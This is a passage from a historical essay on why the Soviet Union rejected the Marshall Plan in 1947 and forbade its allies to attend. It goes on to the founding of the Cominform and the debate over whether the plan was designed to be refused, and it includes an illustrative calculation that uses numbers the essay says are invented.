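Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Czechoslovakia's reversal "nothing less than a declaration of war" over the control of Europe (Smith 1947, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). He thought Moscow had humiliated Prague deliberately, because Prague's reservations would have let it leave the conference later without losing face. But he assumed that the Czechoslovaks had accepted without consulting Moscow. In fact, Masaryk had asked Bodrov, and the Soviet leadership itself had recommended attending. Smith took the reversal as a sign of Soviet firmness, but Moscow was partly correcting its own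 instructions in a hurry.

### Masaryk's remark about being a lackey

Masaryk supposedly told friends that he had gone to Moscow as the foreign minister of a sovereign state and returned as "a lackey of the Soviet Government". Narinsky takes this version from a 1951 memoir by Masaryk's friend Robert Bruce Lockhart, a former British diplomat. Mastný has "stooge" instead of "lackey" and cites an earlier source, an article by the Czech journalist Ivan Herben in *Le Figaro* of 12 August 1948.

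Masaryk had died in March 1948, so he could not confirm or correct either version. He may well have said something similar, but the two reports may not be independent, and the exact words are uncertain. Mastný doubts that the trip changed Masaryk's position as much as the remark implies. Beneš had promised since 1943 that Czechoslovakia would do nothing against Soviet interests, and Masaryk, the democrat, was the first in the Kremlin to assure Stalin that Prague would comply.

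## Why the Soviet Union refused

On 2 July 1947 Moscow refused to join the programme, and on the night of 7 July it ordered its allies to stay away too. A good explanation has to cover both decisions. Stalin told the Czechoslovaks that the western powers were using credits to isolate the Soviet Union, but he said this while trying to make them obey. Parrish and Narinsky report nothing about the Politburo's deliberations on the plan, so historians have to infer much of the leaders' reasoning from telegrams, instructions and behaviour.

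Thomas's article *Why Molotov Said No*, in The Spectator of 18 July 1947, listed the theories already in circulation. Some thought Moscow would not endorse an American claim to lead the world. Others thought it was waiting for an American slump, a better harvest had made it less willing to queue for help, or it expected Congress to turn it down and preferred not to ask. Thomas found all of these too subtle. He believed that Soviet recovery depended on goods from Eastern Europe, and that Moscow panicked when the offer threatened that supply.

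### Losing Eastern Europe

Both archival studies rank control of Eastern Europe first among the reasons for the refusal. Parrish points out that since 1945 Moscow had used bilateral agreements to direct the region's trade towards the Soviet Union. An all-European plan would have redirected this trade and encouraged local politicians who wanted to avoid Soviet domination. The American scholar Marshall Shulman had reached a similar conclusion in 1963, without the Soviet archives.

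Moscow had good grounds for this fear. American officials had agreed in May that eastern countries could join only if they loosened their economic ties to the Soviet Union. In talks in London on 24 June, Bevin told Clayton that "Russia cannot hold its satellites against the attraction of fundamental help". Soviet intelligence obtained an account of the talks, but the five points Narinsky quotes from it do not include Bevin's remark.

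Yet Moscow twice encouraged its allies to take part, on 22 June and 5 July. Trachtenberg (2005) argues in *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy* that Stalin had reason to take the talks seriously in June, because it was still conceivable that the United States would send aid to Eastern Europe without conditions that weakened Soviet control. By 5 July, however, Molotov had heard the British and French terms. Moscow must have believed then that its allies would attend, obstruct the talks and leave when told to, but it seems to have lost this confidence within two days.

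Fear of losing Eastern Europe therefore best explains the Soviet Union's order to its allies. It explains Molotov's departure from Paris less directly, because Bevin and Bidault had asked him only to accept a committee, not to release the allies, though the committee's work might eventually have drawn them toward the West.

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe argued that a divided Europe was possibly the outcome Stalin least wanted. Trachtenberg replied that losing Eastern Europe would obviously have been much worse for Stalin. Trachtenberg is right, and a leader with those priorities may give up a large loan to avoid even a moderate risk to his allies.

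### Economic secrets and the capitalist world

Molotov's instructions forbade him to let the ministers assess any country's resources. According to Mastný, who relied on Caffery's reports, Molotov was prepared in Paris to support the French idea of a steering committee if it did not inquire into resources and gave Germany's former allies at most a consultative role. This suggests that he objected less to the committee than to what it would learn and do. By the time he attacked the whole scheme on 2 July, he no longer expected an agreement.

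Thomas thought Moscow wanted to hide how much it was taking in reparations from Finland, Hungary and Romania. Western governments did not know the amount. If the three countries had come to Paris, the conference would have asked them for a balance sheet of their needs and resources, which would have revealed it. Incomplete reports reaching London suggested that the reparations were ruining Romania.

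This is plausible as one motive, but Thomas had no Soviet documents, and the cables published since then fit his theory badly. On 5 July Moscow told communist leaders in Hungary and Romania to send delegations to Paris. It would hardly have done so if it had mainly feared what they might reveal there. General economic weakness wasn't much of a secret either. Thomas himself noted that *Pravda* reported that Soviet industry was recovering more slowly than planned.

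Revisionist historians see a broader conflict between economic systems. In Parrish's summary, a non-capitalist state naturally refused to enter a capitalist world economy in which it would have been subordinate. Molotov made a similar argument in public. In an extract in Macmillan's *The Marshall Plan and the Soviet Union*, he complained that the United States would have the "decisive hold" on European recovery, and said that countries could not keep their sovereignty if they lost their economic independence.

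Moscow was willing to accept capitalist money. Thomas wrote that it had already sounded out Washington about a loan, and that the idea came to nothing because the Americans wanted political conditions. In June 1947 Molotov hoped for something like Lend-Lease. Trachtenberg concludes that Soviet leaders would gladly have cooperated in return for American aid without political concessions, but adds that rival powers do not usually give each other gifts. The revisionist account is right that Moscow rejected economic integration, but wrong if it implies that Moscow rejected the aid on principle.

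### German reparations

Thomas continued that after Washington made a loan conditional, the Soviet government instead sought reparations from current German production, and when the western powers refused those, it turned to Eastern European industry. He recalled Vyshinsky telling a press conference in Moscow that spring that the Soviet Union would find its five-year plan very hard to carry out without the German deliveries. The Marshall offer threatened both sources of supply, since it would put German coal and factories to work for Western Europe and open Eastern European industry to western buyers.

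Reparations help explain why the three ministers could not agree on Germany, but not why Molotov left, since leaving did nothing to obtain them. Novikov had wanted to attend partly to raise the reparations claim again.

In its message of 7 July, Moscow gave its allies two reasons for staying away and did not mention reparations. Stalin did not bring them up with the Czechoslovaks either, according to their minutes. These omissions are weaker evidence against reparations as a motive than they seem, because Hungary and Romania were themselves paying reparations to the Soviet Union and would not have found the argument attractive.

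### A Western bloc with western Germany in it

Moscow told its allies on 7 July that Britain and France were building a Western bloc that included western Germany. Vyshinsky repeated the charge publicly that September in the *Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*, and also accused the United States of trying to split Europe into two camps. The speech was propaganda and would prove little alone, but it deserves more weight because Soviet leaders had been saying the same thing privately to people they trusted.

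The Czechoslovak minutes contain another piece of evidence, unrelated to American aid. Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating an extension of their wartime treaty, and Stalin and Molotov said they wanted a new clause barring each country from joining coalitions against the other and from any action aimed "directly or indirectly" at the other. Britain had refused, and the talks had stopped. Mastný thinks Stalin wanted the same clause in Czechoslovakia's treaty with France, and describes him as haunted by a nightmare of hostile alliances.

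Parrish and Narinsky disagree about whether Stalin could have tolerated a Western bloc. Parrish thinks he might have accepted one that left Eastern Europe alone, as a legitimate American concern in an area he largely regarded as America's. Narinsky writes that Moscow found any American-dominated bloc "simply intolerable". The demand for the treaty clause supports Narinsky's view, because Stalin was trying to prevent Western coalitions even where Eastern Europe was not at issue. But he gave up influence over the July conference to keep his allies away from it, which suggests that he cared more about them than about preventing a Western bloc.

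If Moscow feared a bloc, it also had a reason to stay in the talks and slow them down. This fear explains Molotov's departure only if he had concluded that he could no longer prevent a bloc. The intelligence he received on 30 June, which Narinsky says made further talks look futile, may have convinced him of this.

### Would Congress pay?

Molotov began in Paris by asking how large the American credits would be and whether Congress would approve them. He soon dropped the question, and Mastný remarks that nobody who knew the American political system could have expected an answer. On 9 July Stalin still called the credits "very uncertain".

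Historians disagree about what Stalin meant. Parrish takes him to mean that the conditions would probably be unacceptable. Mastný thinks he could not believe the United States would be so generous without a hidden purpose. Stalin may also have doubted that the money would come; Novikov had warned Moscow about opposition in Congress.

Doubt that the United States would pay made the offer less attractive, but it was a poor reason for Molotov to leave the talks early, since he could have waited for Congress to decide. It was an even poorer reason to forbid Soviet allies to attend, because American credits could not have lured Czechoslovakia and Poland away if the money was never going to arrive.

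Some French delegates told the Americans they suspected that Moscow was counting on the Europeans to fail to draw up an effective plan, after which Washington would refuse to pay. Mastný finds support for this in Stalin's comment that neither Britain nor France had a kopeck. If the delegates were right, Stalin may have thought he was giving up very little by refusing.

### Ideological suspicion

The historian Adam Ulam, whose argument Parrish summarises, blamed the refusal on the Soviet leaders' suspicion. Ulam saw the Marshall Plan as a defensive effort to contain Soviet power, but "the morbidly suspicious Kremlin mind" interpreted it as an attempt to drive the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Parrish replies that even a far less suspicious leader would have had reason to think so, because American officials did hope to draw some eastern states away from Moscow.

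The Soviet leaders' behaviour also changed faster than their ideology could have. In April Stalin told the American Republican politician Harold Stassen that countries with different economic systems could cooperate in peacetime as they had in the war. He may have said this to please a visitor, but Parrish adds an example from Korea, which the two powers had divided into occupation zones. In February the Soviets accepted American proposals to speed up work on an interim Korean government, and their delegates had instructions to agree to one if left-wing groups from the south got enough seats. The talks failed after Molotov left Paris.

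The Korean example is open to question. Parrish acknowledges that another historian, Kathryn Weathersby, thinks Stalin never wanted a united Korea under an interim government and was not negotiating seriously. But Moscow reopened the talks before Marshall's speech and abandoned them after the Paris meeting, and a constant ideology cannot explain that change.

Ideology sometimes gave Moscow a reason to consider the offer. Varga's Marxist forecast of an American slump implied that Washington had to lend and that Moscow could bargain. Suspicion probably mattered most in how Soviet officials interpreted what Marshall's speech left out. As long as the Americans would not state their terms, the officials had to guess them, and they assumed bad intentions.

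### What Molotov remembered

Molotov told Felix Chuyev in 1979 that the foreign ministry had at first wanted the socialist countries to take part, but soon realised that this was a mistake. In his account, the Americans hoped to bring the Soviet Union into a coalition as a subordinate. "We would have become dependent on them, but we wouldn't really have received anything," he said, adding that the danger was greater for the Czechs and Poles.

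This answer combines three of the motives above: dependence on the United States, doubt about the money and fear for the allies. It should not count as independent confirmation of them, because Molotov was speaking 32 years after the refusal, which he had defended in public at the time.

Chuyev's book consists of dated fragments of conversation, which he arranged by subject. In the English edition, *Molotov Remembers Inside Kremlin Politics* (2022), Molotov sometimes keeps to the official line. When Chuyev asked about Polish officers who had died as Soviet prisoners, Molotov conceded that the Soviets might have shot them, then said he stood by the government's report. At other times he was frank, as when he called the Soviet demand for joint control of the Turkish straits a mistake. In 1974 he said that after the war "we had to consolidate our conquests" in Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia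 and Poland, where the situation was still fluid.

That last remark fits the view that Eastern Europe was the Soviet priority, and Molotov had little reason to invent something so unflattering. But he was describing the early Cold War in general and may not have had the Marshall Plan in mind. He advised Chuyev to check Churchill's memoirs against other sources because Churchill presented the facts in his own way, and Molotov's recollections need the same check.

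### A worked example

The following simple calculation uses invented numbers to make the motives easier to compare.

A government has to decide whether to accept aid worth B, which will arrive with probability q. If it accepts, it must disclose economic information at a cost of D, and it runs a probability p of losing allies worth L. The value of accepting is:

qB − D − pL

Suppose B is 10, q is 0.8, D is 4, p is 0.3 and L is 30. If the government refuses but lets its allies attend, it neither receives nor discloses anything, but the allies deal with the donor on their own and p rises to 0.5. If it refuses and forbids them to attend, it keeps them but loses 3 to resentment and compensation.

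| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the joint programme | 8 − 4 − 9 | −5 |
| Refuse, but let the allies attend | −15 | −15 |
| Refuse and forbid the allies to attend | −3 | −3 |
| Accept aid through separate national requests (D = 2, p = 0.1) | 8 − 2 − 3 | +3 |
| Accept the joint programme with certain payment (q = 1) | 10 − 4 − 9 | −3 |

The Soviet government's best response to the joint programme is to refuse and forbid its allies to take part. It would accept if each country made a separate request, because that requires less disclosure and keeps the allies out of a common plan. Guaranteeing payment or halving the harm from disclosure would, on its own, only make accepting as good as refusing. But if only p, the risk to the allies, falls from 0.3 to 0.1, accepting is worth +1 and the government accepts. The allies are worth so much here that a small change in this risk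 outweighs larger changes in the other terms.

The same numbers may explain why Moscow reversed its position between 5 and 7 July. Letting the allies attend carries an expected loss of 30p, and forbidding them carries a loss of 3, so attendance is the better choice only while p is below 0.1. A government that trusted its allies to obstruct and leave would send them, but it would call them back once their enthusiasm had raised its estimate of the risk, p, above 0.1.

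The government would do better to accept if the aid were worth more than 12.5, or if the government lost more than 5 by forbidding its allies to take part. In 1947 Stalin got Czechoslovakia to withdraw in a day, so the immediate loss from forbidding was low.

The example also leaves out the Western bloc. If refusing strengthens a hostile bloc enough to do more than 2 units of extra harm, accepting is the better choice even with the original numbers. Whether Molotov blundered depends largely on how much harm his refusal did by strengthening the West.

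### Should Molotov have stayed?

Narinsky calls the refusal "a serious diplomatic blunder" because it helped the plan's organisers. He cites a record in Bidault's private papers of a September 1947 conversation, in which Bidault told the former American Secretary of State James Byrnes that he had never understood Molotov's behaviour. Bidault said that the Soviet Union could have shared in the benefits if the plan had worked, and that nobody would have gained anything if it had failed. By leaving, Molotov "had chosen the only way to lose for sure".

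Bidault counted the benefit of the aid but, in the terms of the example, set both the harm from disclosure and the risk to the allies at zero. He had hoped in June that the Soviets would refuse, so his puzzlement is a little surprising, though he may well have expected Molotov to bargain for longer.

Thomas was harsher, writing that Molotov had acted with "an ineptitude that has few parallels in the history of diplomacy". Molotov had spared Bevin and Bidault the trouble of defending their policy, made Americans keener to help Western Europe, and created nearly perfect conditions for a western economic bloc. By overruling Prague, Moscow had also shown the world that it controlled Eastern European foreign policy. Yet Thomas thought the refusal itself was inevitable once Britain and France took Marshall's offer seriously, so his criticism applies best to how Moscow refused.

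Molotov could have stayed in the talks to delay the plan. According to Parrish, the American, British and French governments expected Soviet participation to lead to long bargaining, and they thought Western Europe could not wait. Molotov might have taken a seat on the steering committee, disputed its questions and kept returning to reparations. Congress was also unlikely to vote money for a programme that included the Soviet Union.

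Molotov could not have delayed Bevin and Bidault indefinitely, because they had already agreed to go ahead without him. But if he had kept negotiating, they would have had to end the talks themselves, which would have been awkward for Bidault, who had French voters to consider. Instead, Molotov ended the talks himself after five sessions. The Soviet delegation had also made compromise harder on 30 June when, as Mastný notes, it abandoned its earlier secrecy and announced its position at a press conference.

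A few more weeks of three-power talks would have posed little risk to Moscow, because none of its allies was taking part and it had not yet had to disclose anything. Delay would have become dangerous at a wider conference, where Polish and Czechoslovak officials would have been discussing American credits with Soviet approval. Molotov had good reason to leave before then, but leaving as early as 2 July was probably a mistake.

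The damage is hard to measure because much of it might have happened anyway. Trachtenberg argues that by 1947 the United States naturally wanted Western Europe to recover and organise itself politically, and that the two blocs took years to form. On that view Molotov could have slowed the process but not stopped it. Despite his criticism, Narinsky sees "a certain logic" in the refusal and thinks the outcome partly suited both sides, because the western governments could carry out their programme and the Soviet Union kept control of the countries it cared about most.

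## The founding of the Cominform and the change in Soviet policy

By mid-July 1947 the Soviet Union had given up any say in the recovery programme, and it began to organise opposition from outside. On 22 September delegates from nine communist parties met at Szklarska Poręba, a mountain resort in south-western Poland, and founded the Cominform within a week. The parties came from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia, France and Italy, and each sent two delegates. Zhdanov and Georgi Malenkov represented the Soviet party. The organisers hid the location so well that early Western reports placed the meeting in Warsaw.

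### A conference with a hidden agenda

Moscow had the Polish party send the invitations. *The Beginnings of the Cominform* (Zacharias, 1998) describes the preparations, drawing on research by Leonid Gibianskii and Grant Adibekov in the Russian archives. At the end of July the Polish leaders proposed a conference to exchange information. They said they planned a joint newspaper but no new international body. Gottwald showed little enthusiasm, and the Italian leader, Palmiro Togliatti, was reserved. Tito supported the idea wholeheartedly.

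About a month later Zhdanov sent Stalin a different agenda. After the parties had reported on their own countries, the Soviet delegates would raise the international situation and the coordination of the parties' activities, then propose an information bureau as a coordinating centre. Zhdanov wanted the Poles to present the case for coordination. Moscow did not tell the other parties about the new agenda. *Osnivački sastanak Informbiroa*, a collection of Yugoslav documents on the founding meeting, includes a cable of 14 September in which Tito was still asking Moscow for the main points of the agenda.

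According to Zacharias, Stalin chose to invite the parties that mattered most in a struggle against a Western bloc. From Western Europe he invited only the two largest, the Italian party with about two million members and the French with about one million. Tito also wanted to invite the Greek communists, who were fighting a civil war. Stalin refused because their enemies could then have accused them of taking orders from abroad.

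### The attack on the French and Italian parties

The Eastern European reports, which Parrish quotes from Zhdanov's telegrams to Stalin, confirmed what Moscow had learned in July, that its hold on some allies was weak. József Révai said it was still undecided whether Hungary would become a people's democracy, the communists' name for a state they led, or a "bourgeois" one. He called the country's four-party coalition temporary and unstable. Slánský complained that prewar officials still filled the Czechoslovak civil service.

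Jacques Duclos, who spoke for the French party, annoyed Zhdanov most. Zhdanov told Stalin that Duclos had made "a very poor impression" by defending everything his party had done and pinning its hopes on the coming municipal elections. The French communists had lost their cabinet posts on 5 May and the Italians theirs at the end of that month, but both parties still hoped to return to government through elections.

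This was unfair, because Stalin himself had started the policy of working in coalitions in 1944. Zhdanov thought the Marshall Plan had made it obsolete. He argued that Washington had required France to expel the communists before it could receive American credits, and that Duclos's party had treated this foreign demand as a domestic quarrel. He said both parties had overestimated their opponents, and that they should stop cooperating with parties that served the United States and take direct action against the plan.

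The Yugoslav delegates, Edvard Kardelj and Milovan Djilas, joined the attack after agreeing on it with the Soviet delegation. In their memoirs they disagree about whose idea it was. They went further than Zhdanov by faulting the French and Italians for relying on parliamentary methods at all. Mihály Farkas of Hungary accused the Italians of "parliamentarian cretinism" and boasted that his own party had turned 17 percent of the vote into power.

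Moscow left Zhdanov's criticism out of the published proceedings, along with a passage in which he rebuked parties for constantly stressing their independence from Moscow. Zacharias reads that passage as a warning to every party present. An earlier draft had also criticised the Czechoslovak party for being too moderate in its struggle for power, and the Yugoslav party for complaining that Moscow did not press small countries' demands hard enough.

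### Zhdanov's report on the two camps

Zhdanov gave his main speech, *Report on the international situation to the Cominform* (Zhdanov, 1947), on 25 September. He began by claiming that the war had entirely changed the political landscape. The former allies, he said, had divided into an "imperialist and anti-democratic" camp under the United States and an "anti-imperialist and democratic" camp under the Soviet Union. He presented the Marshall Plan as part of an American programme of global expansion, in which Washington would save a country from hunger, gain control of its economy and then bring obedient parties to power.

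He said that socialism and capitalism would exist side by side for a long time and could cooperate if both kept their agreements. But he compared concessions to the United States with the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938, which left little room for negotiation.

Zhdanov also repeated the forecast of an American slump that Varga had given Molotov in June. Varga's version was an argument for bargaining for credits, but Zhdanov used the forecast to argue for refusing them. If Europeans refused the credits, they would buy fewer American goods, the crisis would arrive sooner, and the United States might have to withdraw its conditions. He therefore thought resistance could work, but this depended on France, Italy and the other recipients turning down money they badly needed.

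### What the parties set up

Several communists later recalled that Gomułka, the general secretary of the Polish party, objected to the new bureau. He feared that it would dictate to its members, as the Communist International, or Comintern, had done. The Comintern was a worldwide organisation of communist parties that Moscow ran from 1919 until Stalin dissolved it in 1943. Gomułka may also have resented that Stalin had used him to invite the other parties without telling him why. He talked of resigning, but his colleagues persuaded him to give way, and on 27 September he proposed the bureau himself.

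It is unclear how many others had doubts. Djilas remembered only the Yugoslav and Soviet delegations as firmly in favour, while Kardelj thought that only the Hungarians and Bulgarians had supported Zhdanov. Gibianskii read the telegrams that Zhdanov and Malenkov sent Stalin during the conference, in which they named the Yugoslav, Czechoslovak, French and Bulgarian parties as firm supporters. The telegrams are better evidence than memoirs from decades later, though Zhdanov and Malenkov had an obvious reason to report success.

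In its founding resolution, the Cominform (1947) called the lack of contact between the parties a serious shortcoming and promised an exchange of experience and "voluntary coordination". The bureau, based in Belgrade, would have two members from each party's central committee, and it published a newspaper, *For a Lasting Peace, for a People's Democracy*. The historical research centre CVCE (2011) says its real function was to keep the Western communist parties under close Soviet control. Popa, in *Rolul Cominformului în politica externă sovietică*, focuses on the east and groups the bureau with the friendship treaties that Moscow used to make neighbouring states dependent on it. Both descriptions fit the conference, where Zhdanov demanded a new policy from the French and Italian parties and open loyalty from all the parties.

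### Late drafts and earlier plans

Parrish compared the drafts of Zhdanov's speech in the Russian party archives and found the "two camps" thesis only in the later ones. In the early drafts, the section that eventually carried the thesis was headed "The USSR, the stronghold of peace, democracy, and socialism". These drafts attacked Western policy as the final one did but did not explicitly divide the world in two. Parrish concludes that the Soviet leaders still had no settled framework for answering the Marshall Plan at the beginning of September, and that the Cominform was an improvised response. He thinks Stalin probably ordered the change to the speech but found no direct evidence of this.

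The drafts are undated, so nobody can say exactly when Zhdanov added the thesis. The idea behind it was older, since Zacharias finds a clear picture of two hostile camps in a speech Zhdanov gave in November 1946. On 18 September 1947, a week before the report, Vyshinsky also charged at the United Nations that the Marshall Plan would split Europe into two camps. He was accusing the Americans of creating a division, whereas Zhdanov took the division as a fact on which communists should base their policy. The late drafts are good evidence that Zhdanov took this step late, but they do not show that Soviet leaders had only just begun to think in such terms.

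Parrish notes that Gibianskii interprets the drafting differently. The two largely agree on the facts, since Zacharias, who relies on Gibianskii and Adibekov, also writes that the thesis was added shortly before the debate and that the final text was harsher than the original. But Gibianskii's findings about the preparations make the conference look less improvised than Parrish suggests. Moscow had the invitations sent in July, and Gibianskii dates its concealed plan for a coordinating bureau to August.

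Communist leaders had discussed such a body more than a year before Marshall's speech. On 17 May 1946, the Hungarian party leader, Mátyás Rákosi, told his central committee of plans for a new International (Rákosi 1946, *Speech by Mátyás Rákosi, General Secretary of the Hungarian Communist Party*). He said it would share each party's experience with the others and help them with objections, but would not direct them from the centre as the Comintern had. It would have to wait until several countries had held elections and the peace treaties were settled.

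According to Zacharias, Stalin himself raised the subject of an information bureau soon afterwards, with Tito and three Bulgarian leaders in Moscow in May and June 1946, and assured them that parties which disagreed with the majority could keep their own views. Gibianskii considers this assurance a tactical trick. In an article for the Cold War International History Project, he adds that relations between communist parties were discussed at Stalin's country house after the formal meeting with Tito on 27 May, though the surviving notes on that conversation are sparse. Stalin returned to the idea of a joint newspaper in talks with Gomułka, probably in the spring of 1947.

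The idea of the Cominform predated the Marshall Plan, but the plan helps explain why Stalin acted when he did and why the bureau began with a campaign against American aid. He had let the matter rest in 1946, and the conditions Rákosi named do not explain the whole delay, because the peace treaties with Germany's smaller allies were ready before the Moscow conference of March 1947.

### Strikes in France and Italy

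Parrish quotes Shulman's observation that strikes broke out in France and Italy within two weeks of the conference, and were so violent that people wondered whether the communists intended a revolution. Militant workers fought government forces, and the unrest temporarily disrupted reconstruction in both countries.

Moscow's part in causing the strikes is harder to judge. Zhdanov had demanded direct action, and the timing fits. But food was short in both countries and workers had grievances of their own, so some would probably have gone on strike without the Cominform. Leaders of the largest French union federation were already promising in mid-September to defend the Soviet Union.

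The strikes failed politically. Parrish writes that they pushed the French and Italian governments further to the right and convinced their leaders to align more closely with the United States. They also hardened Western suspicion of Soviet intentions, which left the Soviet Union and its allies diplomatically isolated. Moscow's campaign thus helped to build the Western bloc it had feared in July. This damage came from what Moscow did after refusing the plan, so it counts more against Soviet policy as a whole than against Molotov's decision to leave Paris.

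### The end of the coalitions in the East

The communists stopped sharing power in Eastern Europe. They greatly increased their influence in Hungary through a rigged election in August 1947, a few weeks before the Cominform met. Over the following year they suppressed or absorbed the remaining parties, and by the end of 1948 they controlled the country completely. They already dominated the governments of Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, where they now removed what little opposition was left.

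Czechoslovakia had the most to lose from the change in Soviet policy. In February 1948 most of the non-communist ministers resigned in a dispute over control of the police, and President Beneš gave way and appointed a communist-dominated cabinet. Gibianskii calls the takeover "Soviet-induced" but does not give his evidence. The criticism in Zhdanov's draft does show that the Soviet leadership had been impatient with the Czechoslovak communists at least five months earlier.

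Moscow also tightened its control over loyal communist governments. In January 1948 the Bulgarian leader Dimitrov told reporters that the Eastern European states, and perhaps Greece, might one day form a federation and a customs union. Tito had arranged to send a division of troops into Albania. Stalin summoned Bulgarian and Yugoslav leaders to Moscow on 10 February. He told them that such moves helped the creators of the Western bloc and gave arguments to American hardliners, who might win that autumn's elections. He proposed that both governments sign protocols promising to consult Moscow on foreign policy.

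Gibianskii doubts that Stalin objected mainly because he feared the American reaction. In the same month Moscow helped bring about the takeover in Prague, which was certain to alarm the West far more than a remark at a press conference. He thinks Stalin mostly objected to allies making decisions without his permission. A customs union might have helped the Eastern economies, much as Western officials hoped closer integration would help theirs, but Stalin did not want his allies to arrange one on their own. Later that year the Cominform expelled Yugoslavia, where it had its headquarters.

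### The Molotov Plan and Comecon

Moscow also had to offer its allies an economic alternative to American aid. It had been making trade and credit agreements with them since 1945, so those of July and August 1947 were less of a direct answer to Marshall than their name, the Molotov Plan, suggests. Moscow mostly supplied raw materials and food, such as grain, coal, cotton and metals, and received manufactured goods and industrial equipment in return.

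Under the new agreements, each ally still dealt with Moscow separately. Moscow could adjust the terms for each one, and none had to open its economy to its neighbours. Moscow was also still collecting reparations from Hungary and Romania, so it was taking goods out of two of the countries it was supposed to be helping.

In January 1949 the Soviet Union and five of its allies founded the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, or Comecon, which gave these bilateral arrangements a common organisation. By then the United States had been financing Western recovery for most of a year. The Marshall Plan explains the founding of Comecon more convincingly than it explains the trade itself, which began earlier.

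### Did the Marshall Plan cause the change?

The American historian William Taubman argued in 1982 that the Marshall Plan caused Stalin to give up a limited détente and turn to confrontation. Parrish reached a similar conclusion from the Russian archives and called the Soviet reaction "a comprehensive shift in grand strategy". In his view, Stalin had hoped until the summer of 1947 for a negotiated settlement on most disputes, including Germany, but the plan convinced him that the West was hostile and that only unilateral action would protect Soviet interests. Parrish considers the result more a tragedy than a crime, because each side provoked the other by trying to defend an unstable position.

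Other historians think Moscow was already on this course and that the plan at most sped it up. *The Economic Policy of the Hungarian Communist Party between 1945 and 1946* (2020) contrasts the views of Mark Kramer and Eduard Mark. Kramer believes that at the end of the war Stalin wanted a security zone of friendly governments, and that he imposed communist regimes later, largely in reaction to Western hostility. Mark believes that Moscow meant to strengthen the communist parties from the start. In *Das Zentralkomitee der WKP(B) und das Ende der "nationalen Wege zum Sozialismus"* (1994), Muraschko, Noskowa and Wolokitina trace the postwar coalitions to a 1935 speech by Dimitrov, and write that Dimitrov never intended communist participation to support bourgeois democracy.

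Western diplomats had made a version of this argument in October 1947. By Zacharias's account, they saw the Cominform as more than a mechanical reaction to the Marshall Plan, because Soviet newspapers and speeches had been making the same accusations for a year. They traced the change to February 1946, when Stalin said in an election speech that there would be wars as long as capitalism existed.

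If the Marshall Plan caused the change in Soviet policy, that policy should have been noticeably milder before Marshall proposed the plan on 5 June 1947. It was not milder in Poland, where the authorities arrested opposition activists and struck candidates off the lists during the campaign for the January 1947 election. Officials then credited the communist-led bloc with about 80 percent of the vote.

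The timing of events in Hungary also counts against Parrish's argument. He lists the fall of Ferenc Nagy, the non-communist prime minister, among the results of the new policy. But Nagy resigned under communist pressure at the end of May, several days before Marshall spoke at Harvard. His fall therefore could not have been a reaction to the Marshall Plan, though it could have been a reaction to earlier Western policy, since American aid to Greece and Turkey was already public.

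| Area | Before Marshall's speech | After the Soviet refusal | Likely effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Communists rig the January election. | They remove the remaining opposition. | Small |
| Hungary | Nagy is forced out. | Rigged election, then full control by the end of 1948. | Some acceleration |
| Czechoslovakia | A working coalition governs. | Communists take over in February 1948. | Probably considerable |
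| France and Italy | Communists leave government but keep to elections. | Moscow orders direct action, and strikes follow. | Large |
| Eastern trade | Bilateral agreements with Moscow. | More agreements, then Comecon. | Mainly on organisation |

The strongest evidence for a turning point comes from Western Europe. For more than three months after the French and Italian communists lost their cabinet posts, they kept trying to return to government, and Duclos was surprised in September to hear that this was a mistake. If Moscow had already chosen confrontation in the spring, it would have had little reason to let its two largest Western parties continue the old policy. The expulsions may have contributed to the change, but Zhdanov interpreted even these as preparation for American credits.

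The two explanations conflict less if we separate Stalin's aims from his methods. Zacharias points out that a government may hope to avoid confrontation and still have far-reaching ambitions, and cites Soviet designs on the Turkish straits. Parrish's documents show that Stalin changed his methods in the summer of 1947, but they provide much less evidence about whether he had ever been willing to leave Czechoslovakia or Hungary outside communist control permanently.

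Even Stalin's methods did not become equally aggressive everywhere. In May 1947 Zhdanov had refused to supply the Greek communists with military equipment. At the meeting of February 1948, after the strikes in France and Italy, Stalin said that the Greek guerrillas should give up if they had no prospect of winning, because Britain and the United States would do all they could to keep the country.

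## Was the offer designed to be refused?

Charles Kindleberger, an economist who worked on the Marshall Plan at the State Department, later admitted he had been greatly relieved when the Soviet Union stayed out, according to *The tragedy of American diplomacy*. It is tempting to conclude from remarks like this that the offer was a trick, meant to make Moscow refuse and take the blame for dividing Europe. But people can welcome a refusal that they did nothing to bring about. The accusation runs together four separate claims:

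- The planners expected the Soviet Union to refuse.
- They hoped it would refuse.
- They chose the terms in order to make it refuse.
- They chose the terms for other reasons and accepted a refusal as a side effect.

The offer was designed to be refused only if its terms were chosen to cause a refusal. Planners may also have had different aims, and someone who wanted to keep the Soviet Union out may still have wanted Czechoslovakia and Poland in.

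### What the historians argue

Parrish writes that the Western powers designed the programme "to ensure that Moscow would not participate". He says they wanted to avoid long bargaining with the Soviets. He still calls the plan mainly defensive, because its main purpose was to stabilise Western Europe, but adds that the Western powers also hoped to draw some of Moscow's allies westward.

These two judgements are compatible, since a government may shut out a difficult partner simply to save time. But most of Parrish's evidence that the offer was designed to be refused shows only that officials hoped it would be. He relies on the cable in which Caffery reported what Bevin and Bidault wanted. He also writes that Clayton and Bevin discussed in London how to preclude Soviet participation without openly banning it, and cites the record of their meeting on 24 June. The minutes of 26 June show the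 two men going through the reasons Moscow would qualify for very little aid, which falls short of planning to exclude it.

In a 2005 article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe make a broader case against American policy, arguing that it did as much as Soviet actions to divide Europe, and perhaps more. By the late spring of 1947, they write, American officials had concluded that the Soviet Union would have to stay out, and the Truman administration never did anything to make its participation easier. The terms for Eastern Europe also threatened Moscow's weak economic hold on the region. The American economy was at least six times the size of the Soviet one, so Stalin could not compete with American money. He responded by turning a loose sphere of influence into a tightly controlled bloc.

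Cox and Kennedy-Pipe still hold Stalin responsible for Eastern Europe's fate. They also quote William Cromwell, a scholar broadly sympathetic to American policy, who found almost no sign that officials in Washington saw the plan as a way to reduce tension with Moscow.

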